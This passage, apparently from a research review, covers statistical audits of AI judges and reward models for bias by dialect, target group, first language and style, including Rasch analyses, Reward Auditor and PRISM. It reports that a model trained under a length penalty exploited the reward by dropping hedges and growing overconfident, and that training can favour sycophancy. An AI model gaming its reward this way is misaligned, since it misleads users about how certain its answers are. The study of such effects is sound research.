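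Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call comments hateful. Severity, which is higher for models less likely to call a comment hateful, had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. The researchers suggest that newer training methods, more reasoning or better judgment could explain this.

The models also differed from people on particular questions. After the analysis accounted for each model's general severity, all nine were more likely than people to answer yes to the overall question about hate speech, and they were generally less likely to report dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, one comment told an immigrant in profane terms to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The researchers think the models interpret the severe questions more literally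 than people do and apply the general label more broadly.

### Results by target group

For the test of differential rater functioning, the same nine models rated 5,990 comments. At least four people had rated each comment, and at least 75 per cent of those raters agreed on the single group it targeted. The researchers estimated β for each model and each of 14 groups. Of the resulting 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant.

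| Group the comment targets | Odds ratios | Models' tendency, compared with their own general severity |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | below 1 for all nine models | quicker to see hatefulness |
| Jewish people | below 1 for most models | mostly quicker |
| Gay people | generally above 1 | slower |
| Black people | above 1 for most of the more capable models, below 1 for the less capable ones | depends on the model |

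Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms.

Chance can't explain so many significant results. If no model had treated any group differently, about six of the 126 terms would have been significant at the 5 per cent level, and about 13 at the 10 per cent level. But some terms are estimated from thousands of ratings, which can make even small differences significant, so the count doesn't show how many are large enough to matter.

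Each odds ratio is also relative to the model's own general severity. If a model has a severity of −0.5 and a β of 0.2 for comments about gay people, its total severity for those comments is −0.3. It is less likely to flag them than other comments, but still more likely to flag them than a human rater with a severity of zero. A model that was equally oversensitive about all 14 groups would show no differential rater functioning.

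This study groups comments by the people they target, not by who wrote them, so its results don't show whether the models treat writers equally. A model could have an odds ratio of 1 for every target and still rate harmless comments in AAE as hateful. To test for that, a researcher would use the same equation but group the comments by dialect instead of target.

The deviations are also relative to human ratings, so the odds ratios for Muslims could mean either that the models exaggerate hostility towards Muslims or that the human raters understate it.

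The group pattern may also arise because comments about different groups are hateful in different ways. If comments about one group call for violence more often, and the models interpret the violence question too literally, they will seem less likely to flag hatred of that group. The equation for target groups leaves out the models' deviations on particular questions. Including both group and question terms in one statistical model would show how much of the group pattern remains.

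### What happens without human anchors

AI raters could also set the scale themselves, which would be much cheaper. Sachdeva and Boudol tried this by fitting the model to the nine AI raters alone. The resulting scores ranked the comments almost as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were further apart than on the human scale, and their thresholds were out of order. Thresholds are in order when "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree" does, and the AI raters didn't use the answers that way on these three questions.

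Agreement between the AI raters gave little sign of the problem. On the violence question, their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, which was higher than the human raters' 0.70.

AI and human scales can differ much more on quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people and 17 small AI judges had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The AI scale seemed more reliable than the human one (0.95 against 0.86), but the two sets of quality scores correlated at only 0.37.

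Random error doesn't account for this, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.41, if the reliability figures are right. So the judges were consistently measuring something that overlapped only partly with what the people measured. Much of the difference came from weaker judges and non-expert raters, since the rank correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues compared the seven largest judges with three experts.

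Even then, different cases were difficult for the two panels. The researchers measured difficulty by how far the ratings of a summary differed from the model's predictions. The rank correlation for difficulty between the experts and the larger AI judges was only 0.09. Across the full panels, AI judges had the most trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people had the most trouble with coherence. A group whose texts contain many factual claims might therefore get less dependable scores from AI judges than from people, even if the average scores match.

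### English learners and first languages

Studies of student work come closer to the question about dialects because they compare AI and human scores for groups of writers. Guo and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to score answers to 21 science questions. They compared the gap in average scores between English learners and other students under AI and human scoring. As in the aiDIF package's comparison of human and AI scores, any difference between the two gaps comes from the AI.

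The researchers found no distortion when the training data included about 30,000 or 1,000 learners' answers, but they saw signs of a problem with about 200. This makes the shortage of AAE in preference data more worrying. Even 1,000 examples may not be enough for a reward model, which has to score answers to every kind of request, not just one science question.

Models trained on a balanced mix of students, or on learners alone, produced a smaller gap between learners and other students than human raters did. The smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because a model whose scores rise less steeply with human scores also narrows the gap between groups. Comparing learners and other students with the same human score would help to distinguish fairer scoring from this flattening.

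In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had learned to score from 480 essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, including 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model's band matched theirs 78 per cent of the time. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones.

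The bands are wide, though, so they match the essays only roughly. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5. In the human ratings, 61 per cent of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' medium essays are therefore probably closer to the top of the medium band. If quality is normally distributed in each group, they would average about a quarter of a point higher than the Japanese speakers', even with perfectly fair scoring. Only a larger gap would be evidence of bias between these two groups. The public data don't include the exact human scores, which would allow a closer match.

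### Severity, halo and new versions in essay scoring

AI judges differ widely in how severely they mark. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten language models and two qualified raters mark Chinese writing by 30 American college students. On overall scores, the models' severity ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. For the same piece of writing, ChatGPT 3.5's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about five times Gemini 2.0's. The sample was small and the models are now old.

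*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 newer judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points higher than the human raters did, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would miss the 219-point difference in severity.

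Sunkavalli also found signs that the judges' severity changes with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, though part of this pattern is regression to the mean.

Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on English essays with two independent human ratings, grouping the essays by the first rating and comparing the judges' scores with the second. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. Where it holds, a group that writes more of the strong essays will lose more points than other groups, even if the judge's scores don't depend on who wrote them. An analysis with only a β for each group could make this look like bias against that group.

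Halo is another rater effect, in which a general impression of a text influences the marks for each separate point. It could lead a judge to give texts in a dialect lower marks on most rubric items at once, and in tests of differential item functioning (DIF) that bias would look like lower quality.

When AI judges and trained people marked the same English essays on the same rubric in Sunkavalli's study, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the stronger halo. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested that AI judges might show more halo than trained people, but the two groups had marked different essays on different rubrics. Asking a judge for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

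A judge's severity can also change between versions. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while the one from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores by more than chance would. A researcher who scored one group's essays before such an update and another group's after it could find a large gap between the groups even if neither version was biased. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

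A small set of human-scored essays can correct much of a judge's general severity. Without correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average deviation on 10 human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about individual essays, which a fixed correction can't remove. It also can't remove any difference in severity between groups. Neither essay collection records who the students were, so Sunkavalli couldn't test for such differences.

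### Why consistency comes first

A comparison between groups is hard to interpret if the judge's scores depend on incidental details of its prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* therefore requires a judge to pass two consistency tests before it is compared with people. The researchers make three altered versions of the judge's prompt, one with typing errors, one with added line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. They then fit one item response model to the scores from these versions and the original.

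The first test checks whether the model's estimates of quality are about equally spread out within each rating, whichever prompt the judge received. The spread should vary by no more than 10 per cent between prompts. The second test is reliability:

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance).

It should be at least 0.7, meaning that no more than 30 per cent of the variation is error.

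None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. On the helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o passed both. On coherence, no judge reached a reliability of 0.7. In experiments with a dialogue dataset, more detailed instructions mostly helped with the first test, and switching from a three-point to a five-point scale modestly improved reliability.

Low reliability can create the appearance of DIF when the judge's own scores serve as the matching variable, because equal scores don't mean equal quality when the groups' averages differ. For two responses with the same score from different groups,

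expected difference in quality = (1 − ρ) × difference in the groups' average quality.

If the groups differ by one standard deviation in quality and the reliability is 0.7, responses with equal scores still differ by 0.3 standard deviations in quality. With a reliability of 0.4, the lowest in the coherence results, they differ by 0.6. The researcher would think these responses were equally good and could mistake this difference in quality for bias. Human ratings used for matching have the same problem, which is one reason to collect several for each text.

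The prompt can also affect how severely an AI rater judges comments. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, most models became less likely to call comments hateful. The change was significant for the four least capable models, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. The researchers didn't report whether the differences between target groups changed as well as overall severity. Repeating the group analysis with the questions reversed would show which of those differences come from the model and which from the question order.

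Researchers should also check whether a judge scores consistently within each group. A judge that scores Standard American English (SAE) consistently but African American English (AAE) erratically could pass both tests on a dataset that is mostly SAE.

A judge can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges met a common standard for consistency with just one set of scores per essay. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater was.

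### Applying the model to a reward model

A many-facet Rasch analysis of a trained reward model would need a set of AAE and SAE responses that people have rated on a rubric. Each response needs several raters, each rater should see both dialects, and the raters' assignments must overlap so that the analysis can separate the effect of a strict rater from that of a weak response. Most current datasets don't meet these requirements.

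The researcher would first fit the model to the human ratings and check the raters for differential functioning, since a bias that most of them share would become part of the scale. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes adjusting for individual raters when calibrating reward models, warns that pooling their ratings produces a model of an average rater who matches no real person. Placing the raters on a common scale also shows how they differ in severity before those differences affect the reward model's results.

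The researcher then has to treat the reward model as a rater. The Rasch equation works with ordered ratings on several items, so it suits reward models that score attributes such as helpfulness and correctness separately. The researcher would divide each attribute's scores into a few ordered categories, fix the text scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimate the reward model's severity and its β for each dialect. The reward model's scores must measure the same attributes as the human ratings, or the human item difficulties won't apply.

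Most reward models give only one score. For these, researchers can still use the human-only Rasch model to estimate θ for each response, then use θ as the measure of quality in the linear regression for continuous rewards, with a separate intercept for each prompt. That regression can also detect non-uniform DIF, which a single β for each dialect would miss. It needs no rubric scores from the reward model, so researchers could use it with almost any existing reward model.

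By a rough calculation, the Rasch version needs about 340 independent ratings in each dialect to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in severity of 0.43 logits between two dialects. Testers start to call DIF moderate at about that size. The calculation assumes yes-or-no ratings that are evenly split. If each response is rated on five independent rubric items, 68 responses per dialect would be enough. With a strong halo, the five marks carry little more information than one, so the researcher might need close to 340 responses per dialect, and more still to allow for error in the human scale.

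## Experiments that change style and leave content alone

Style experiments stay within one variety of a language and change fewer features of a text at once than dialect rewriting or translation does. A researcher lengthens a response, adds bold type or makes the tone more formal while keeping the claims the same, then measures how much the score changes. The two styles correspond to the two groups in a test for differential item functioning (DIF).

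### Making the edits

Correlations between style and score are the easiest evidence of style bias to collect, but also the weakest. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts a response's characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold-type markers to show whether scores rise with the counts. But longer answers may score higher because they contain more useful information, which would be a real difference in quality (impact) rather than bias. Editing a response's style and comparing its scores before and after separates the two explanations, as long as the edit preserves the content.

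*DynaCF* (2026) includes automatic checks for changes in content. The method shortens only redundant text and rejects versions that share too few words or word pieces with the original. In mathematics and code, where a small edit can make an answer wrong, the overlap must be higher and every number must remain. These checks catch clumsy edits but could miss the deletion of the word "not", which would barely reduce the overlap.

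Removing an attribute from a text seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two AI judges rated rewrites from 1 to 10. When a model simply rewrote a text to add an attribute, both judges' ratings averaged about 9.4, compared with 8.0 and 8.4 when it removed one. A more guided method scored above 9 for both adding and removing attributes.

Researchers can also look for real pairs of responses in which style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one of its test sets from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the shorter response would get every pair right, so a high score on this set alone doesn't show that a model responds to content.

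### When style is part of quality

Whether an edit should change the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that more formal wording is irrelevant when a judge checks a claim against its evidence, but relevant when the judge assesses tone. The size of the edit is a poor guide to whether the score should change, since changing "some" to "all" can alter a claim more than rewriting a paragraph.

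| Change | Probably irrelevant | Probably part of quality |
|---|---|---|
| More length | repeats a point already made | adds a step or condition the reader needs |
| More formatting | puts a one-line answer in bold | sets out ten instructions as a list |
| More formal tone | the user asked for a fact | the user asked for a business letter |
| More confidence | rarely | the evidence is strong enough to support it |

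In practice, length was the hardest style feature to change without changing content. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to lengthen scientific sentences without changing what they claimed. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which are claims themselves. In 67 per cent of a first batch of 46 sentence pairs, at least two of the three human annotators thought that one version overclaimed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11 per cent.

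The annotators still disagreed about added descriptions, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" in place of "aerosols". One thought the extra detail changed the claim in 32 of the 46 pairs, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers therefore dropped both length edits. A specialist would probably call the aerosol description padding, but a beginner might need it, so a test of length bias has to specify the reader.

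Changing how confident a text sounds can also change its content. Chen and colleagues first listed adding hedges, such as "may", among their harmless edits, then removed it because a hedge changes how strongly a sentence makes its claim. JudgeBiasBench, another test set in *BiasReducer*, classes assertiveness and concreteness as superficial. But concrete advice is often more useful than vague advice, so some of what it counts as bias may be a correct response to quality.

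### Invariance and responsiveness

A judge that passes every style test may be scoring only the content, or it may be giving every text the same score. A constant score also satisfies measurement invariance, with a slope of zero in every group.

Chen and colleagues therefore measure two things:

invariance S = share of content-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged

responsiveness R = share of content-changing edits that change the verdict.

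A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The researchers prove that every combination in between is possible, so even a perfectly invariant judge could have any level of responsiveness. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

To measure both, they tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim, for example from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The harmless edits changed the formatting, register or order of clauses.

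Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which version had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which they agreed less than 75 per cent of the time. That left 246 content-changing edits and 96 harmless ones. Because people decided which edits should matter, the test compares models with human judgment rather than with another model's opinion.

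Seven judges then graded the sentences. A stricter cutoff between verdicts can make a judge look more stable but less sensitive, so the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that gave an invariance of at least 0.90. At those cutoffs, average invariance was 0.945 and average responsiveness was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts. They may have caught some of the others by chance, since their verdicts also changed after 5.5 per cent of the harmless edits.

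| Judge | Invariance | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Llama 4 Scout ties for the highest invariance of the seven judges but has the lowest responsiveness. Someone who chooses a judge by its resistance to style changes could easily pick the least responsive one.

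All seven judges detected a widening of a claim's scope more often than an increase in its strength (0.383 against 0.262 on average). They were worst at detecting a deleted hedge, which changed only 21 per cent of verdicts. Training a language model on such a judge's scores would do little to preserve its hedges.

The study covers English scientific claims and mostly small or cheap models, so stronger judges may do better. Its invariance figure excludes the length edits and covers only changes to formatting, register and clause order.

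Because a reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, a researcher can compare how much a style change and a content change each affect the score. If adding bold type raises a score by 0.3 points and correcting a factual error raises it by 0.6, the bold type has half the effect of the correction. This ratio can be compared across reward models with different score scales. It is undefined for a model that reacts to neither change, because the effect of the correction is zero.

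### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the better response when the texts change. It measures confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73. If rewriting both responses changes the scores to 2.5 and 2, confidence falls to 0.62. Pairwise accuracy would not detect this drop, because the better response still scores higher.

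The method subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it, for every pair. The effect size is Cohen's d for these differences. To check for chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one:

p = (count + 1) / (number of random trials + 1).

If 4 of 999 random trials match or exceed the real result, p is 0.005. This test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, which matters because the researchers found they often weren't. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for testing many changes.

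Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models, including some language models prompted to judge, with five changes to the prompt and five to the responses. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, their detailed results give these counts:

| Change | Models with a significant fall in confidence | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: extra quotation marks | 2 | 0.31 |
| Prompt: odd spacing around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
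| Prompt: random username added | 12 | 0.51 |
| Prompt: random web link added | 13 | 0.53 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 0.39 |
| Responses: longer | 4 | 0.77 |
| Responses: Markdown structure | 9 | 0.91 |
| Responses: synonyms | 20 | 0.45 |
| Responses: translated | 22 | 0.74 |
| Responses: translated, with Markdown | 11 | 0.70 |

The researchers write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt and response changes. But in the detailed results, only 15 models had a significant fall for at least one change of each kind. Seven had a significant fall for response changes only, and four had none.

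The small number of failures for length doesn't rule out length bias in most reward models. Zang and colleagues define the test with both responses changed, so a bonus for length would mostly cancel out. The test therefore mainly detects a loss of ability to tell good responses from bad ones, as in non-uniform DIF. Also, only falls in confidence count as failures, so the test doesn't flag a Skywork model that became much more confident when the responses were longer or had more structure (effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49).

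The synonym result depends on whether the rewriting preserved the content. In the published example, the original calls the Danish dish flæskesteg "roast beef" made from pork belly, while the rewritten version correctly calls it roasted pork belly. If the rewriting corrected errors like this in the worse responses, the reward models' lower confidence was justified. The example of added length also changes the content: the short answer correctly works out that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday, but the long one concludes that it is a Wednesday. Two examples don't show how common such errors are, but they make it hard to accept the researchers' suggestion that reward models rely more on matching words than on meaning.

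Far fewer models failed in other subjects. Synonyms significantly lowered confidence for three models in mathematics and one in code. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust in objective subjects, but many of the models may already have had low confidence before the change. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compared 12 earlier reward models and found accuracy of only 50 to 58 per cent on RM-Bench's code questions. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a confidence of 0.5 before and after any change, so it would pass every test in Reward Auditor.

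Zang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's failures predict problems in training. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data. GPT-4o then compared the two language models. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the model trained on altered data won (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, so it would probably be weaker across all 26 reward models.

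### Training a reward model to ignore several features

Ye and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which is unrelated to the dataset of conversations with the same name. It adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) − λ1 × K) + λ2 × sum of squared correlations.

K measures how similar two responses are in style. It is 1 when they match on every measured feature and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it makes the loss larger for pairs with similar styles, so training puts more weight on pairs in which style can't explain the preference. The effect is small because λ1 never exceeds 0.1. The second term penalises correlation between the scores and each feature within a training batch.

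A program measures length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. Ye and colleagues also list creativity and helpfulness among the features. If the penalty also applies to creativity and helpfulness, it discourages the reward model from measuring part of quality. Even for length, zero correlation is the right target only if longer answers are no better on average.

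On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the benchmark's bias towards short responses. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response is the correct choice in 59.7 per cent of RewardBench pairs, so removing a preference for longer responses should raise accuracy there even if the model understands content no better.

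RM-Bench is less vulnerable to this problem, because a predictor that used only surface features got 54.7 per cent of the benchmark's pairs right. PRISM averaged 71.0 on it, against 70.1 for the best earlier model in the comparison. But on its hard pairs, where style favours the worse response, PRISM scored 46.9, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Several earlier models did better on these pairs, scoring up to 53.0.

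Yet the correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero on the same benchmark. Formatting may explain this, since it varies in RM-Bench but wasn't on PRISM's list of features. Language models trained with PRISM did win more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model or two other repairs, and their answers were of moderate length.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

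Removing one bias can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model using a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

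Without the penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers attribute them to hedging. Hedges add length, and reward models tend to score confident text higher, so dropping hedges can both reduce the penalty and raise the score. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which alone could have lowered accuracy.

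A simple case shows how the pressure moves. Assume that the reward rises in a straight line with length and with confidence, that both features are normally distributed, and that longer answers contain more hedges. Write w_c and w_l for the weights on confidence and length, and β for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. The best possible trained model then differs from the starting model in average confidence by

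(variance of confidence × w_c + covariance of confidence and length × w_l) / β.

If the variance is 1, the covariance is −0.5, and both weights and β are 1, confidence rises by 0.5. If a repair then sets the weight on length to zero, confidence rises by 1 instead. The weight on confidence has not changed, but the reward for length had favoured long, hedged answers, which held confidence down. An audit of the repaired reward model would show no new bias, because the change appears only in the language model trained with it.

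Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. They construct four cases in which the reward model, its repair and every result on a fixed test set are identical, and only the starting language model differs. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves quality but shifts another unwanted feature, one lowers quality and shifts another feature, and one only lowers quality. No score calculated from the fixed test set can distinguish the four cases, even if the true quality of every response in it is known.

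### Checking repairs after training

Two published repairs for length bias show the same gap between a test set and actual use. Lamparth and colleagues applied them to five reward models and used the repaired scores for best-of-N sampling. On a set of general requests, one repair cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of the four had a stronger length bias than before the repair. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers.

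A new correction can also interfere with an earlier one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models already trained to avoid length bias, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without overcorrecting it or shifting it to another feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve showed an improvement after training or selection but didn't track the other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure quality after training or selection.

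The researchers recommend testing each repair by using the reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. They would measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after. Sycophancy is worth tracking because a length penalty could favour it. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

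Repairing several features together, as PRISM does, leaves fewer features for training to exploit, but training can still exploit one that nobody measured. Repairs aimed at groups, such as per-language offsets, need the same check. A developer who removes a penalty on African American English (AAE) should measure length, confidence and accuracy in both dialects after training, as well as the gap in scores.

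## When the tests mislead

An audit of a reward model can find bias where there is none or miss bias that exists. This usually happens because the researcher wrongly assumed that something was sound, such as the measure of quality, the pairs of texts or the rating scale.

### Scorers that share a bias

A researcher without human ratings may use other AI scorers to decide which responses are equally good. If those scorers share a bias, a test for differential item functioning (DIF) detects only departures from that bias. Suppose five scorers rate the same responses. Four take one point off every response in African American English (AAE), and the fifth does not. Robust scaling relies on the majority, so it will treat the one-point drop as a real difference in quality. The fifth scorer will then appear to favour AAE by one point, and the audit will flag it instead of the four biased scorers.

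A real reward model that favours Standard American English (SAE) could appear to favour African American English (AAE) if it is compared with the average model. In the fixed-prompt test by Mire and colleagues, models preferred SAE after SAE prompts by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, and the least affected model did so by 0.39. Measured against the average, that model would appear to favour AAE by 0.23 standard deviations.

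Some evidence suggests that AI judges do share biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Three AI judges from different developers and 151 people then rated samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges may therefore share an idea of good behaviour with the models they rate. Contreras calls this suggestive, because 25 models are too few to rule out simpler explanations.

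The result for verbosity is easier to interpret. The judges' combined ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Judges that all rely on length will agree with each other, so measuring their agreement can't reveal that reliance.

Other biases differ between judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that ten judges had no significant preference for their own work on average, but differed widely from one another. A mixed panel would partly cancel a bias of that kind. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) tested for a preference for AI-assisted writing in scientific peer review. Reviews written with AI help gave higher ratings than human reviews of the same papers, by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for the rest. The 0.24 points are general leniency, and the evidence that AI-assisted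 papers get an extra 0.10 is weak (p = 0.058). None of these studies tested dialect, so a researcher can't assume that judges from several developers will cancel each other's dialect bias.

### Anchors and a labelled sample

Anchor answers of known quality seem to solve this problem, but a judge may not recognise their quality. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, checked six judges with answers that they knew to be right or wrong:

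| | Average rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | Average rating of wrong answers | Correct answers rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 73.3% |
| Judge also sees the benchmark's correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 97.5% |

Without the correct answer, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 3.30 points to 1.59. The statistical model that combined the ratings converged well, meaning that its estimates had settled, but this did not reveal that the scale was weak. In a dialect audit, a researcher should include right and wrong anchors in both dialects and check that the judge separates them equally well.

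Anchors also can't show that a judge is equally accurate on everything else. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges that compare versions of an AI system, recommends keeping anchors to detect changes in the judge, but not treating them as proof of validity. For that, it recommends drawing tasks at random and getting an outside verdict on both versions of each. The same method works for two dialects. In its simplest form,

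corrected gap = judge's gap on all prompts + (reference gap − judge's gap) on the labelled sample.

Suppose a judge scores AAE answers 0.6 points lower than SAE ones across 5,000 prompts. On a random sample of 300, the gap is 0.5 in the judge's scores and 0.1 in the reference scores. The corrected gap is 0.6 + (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the judge's errors account for about 0.4 of the original 0.6. Because the sample is random, this corrected gap is an unbiased estimate even if the judge makes different errors in each dialect.

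Detecting small gaps takes large samples, though. In one comparison in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would have taken 778 labelled tasks without the judge's verdicts. Even with them, a benchmark with a few hundred labelled tasks would have been too small.

The reference labels also need to come from outside the group of scorers being tested. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used ratings from language models as its reference and checked them against ratings from a second family of models. It acknowledges that the two families could agree and still both be very wrong, and that only human labels could show whether its main rater was a suitable reference.

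### Human raters who mark down a dialect

Human labels have the same weakness if the raters are prejudiced. Suppose raters take half a point off AAE answers for no good reason. A reward model that copies them will show no DIF when the researcher matches answers on human ratings, while a fair model will appear to favour AAE by half a point.

If people and a reward model are both biased against AAE, the measured DIF understates the model's penalty. A model that scores AAE 0.4 points lower than people do has a true penalty of 0.4 if people don't penalize AAE, and 0.9 if they take off 0.5. A researcher who can't measure the human penalty can at least report a range like this. The human penalty may well be larger than the model's, as it was in some essay-grading experiments with GPT-4.

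A better approach is to measure the raters' own bias by showing some raters the Standard American English (SAE) version of each answer and others the African American English (AAE) version, so that nobody compares the two directly. If the two versions are equally good, the average difference in their ratings is how much the raters penalize AAE. Both groups should include raters who speak AAE, because a reader who doesn't know habitual "be" may sincerely find a clear sentence confusing.

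Some tasks don't need a rater's opinion. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code, and the result doesn't depend on the dialect of the explanation. These checks measure correctness but not tone or clarity, where prejudice is probably more of a problem.

Even unprejudiced people can disagree about what an instruction means. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many items allow several reasonable ratings, but raters usually have to choose one. People and AI judges may choose differently from the same set of reasonable ratings. For example, if 3 and 4 are both reasonable clarity ratings for AAE answers, people might choose 4 while the judge chooses 3, and the audit would report a one-point penalty. Letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable would show whether the judge's choice was among them.

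### Pairs that differ in more than dialect

In paired experiments, if the two versions of a text differ in naturalness or meaning as well as dialect, the effect can look like dialect bias. This may be why reward models penalised text converted into African American English (AAE) but, on the whole, did not penalise AAE written by people.

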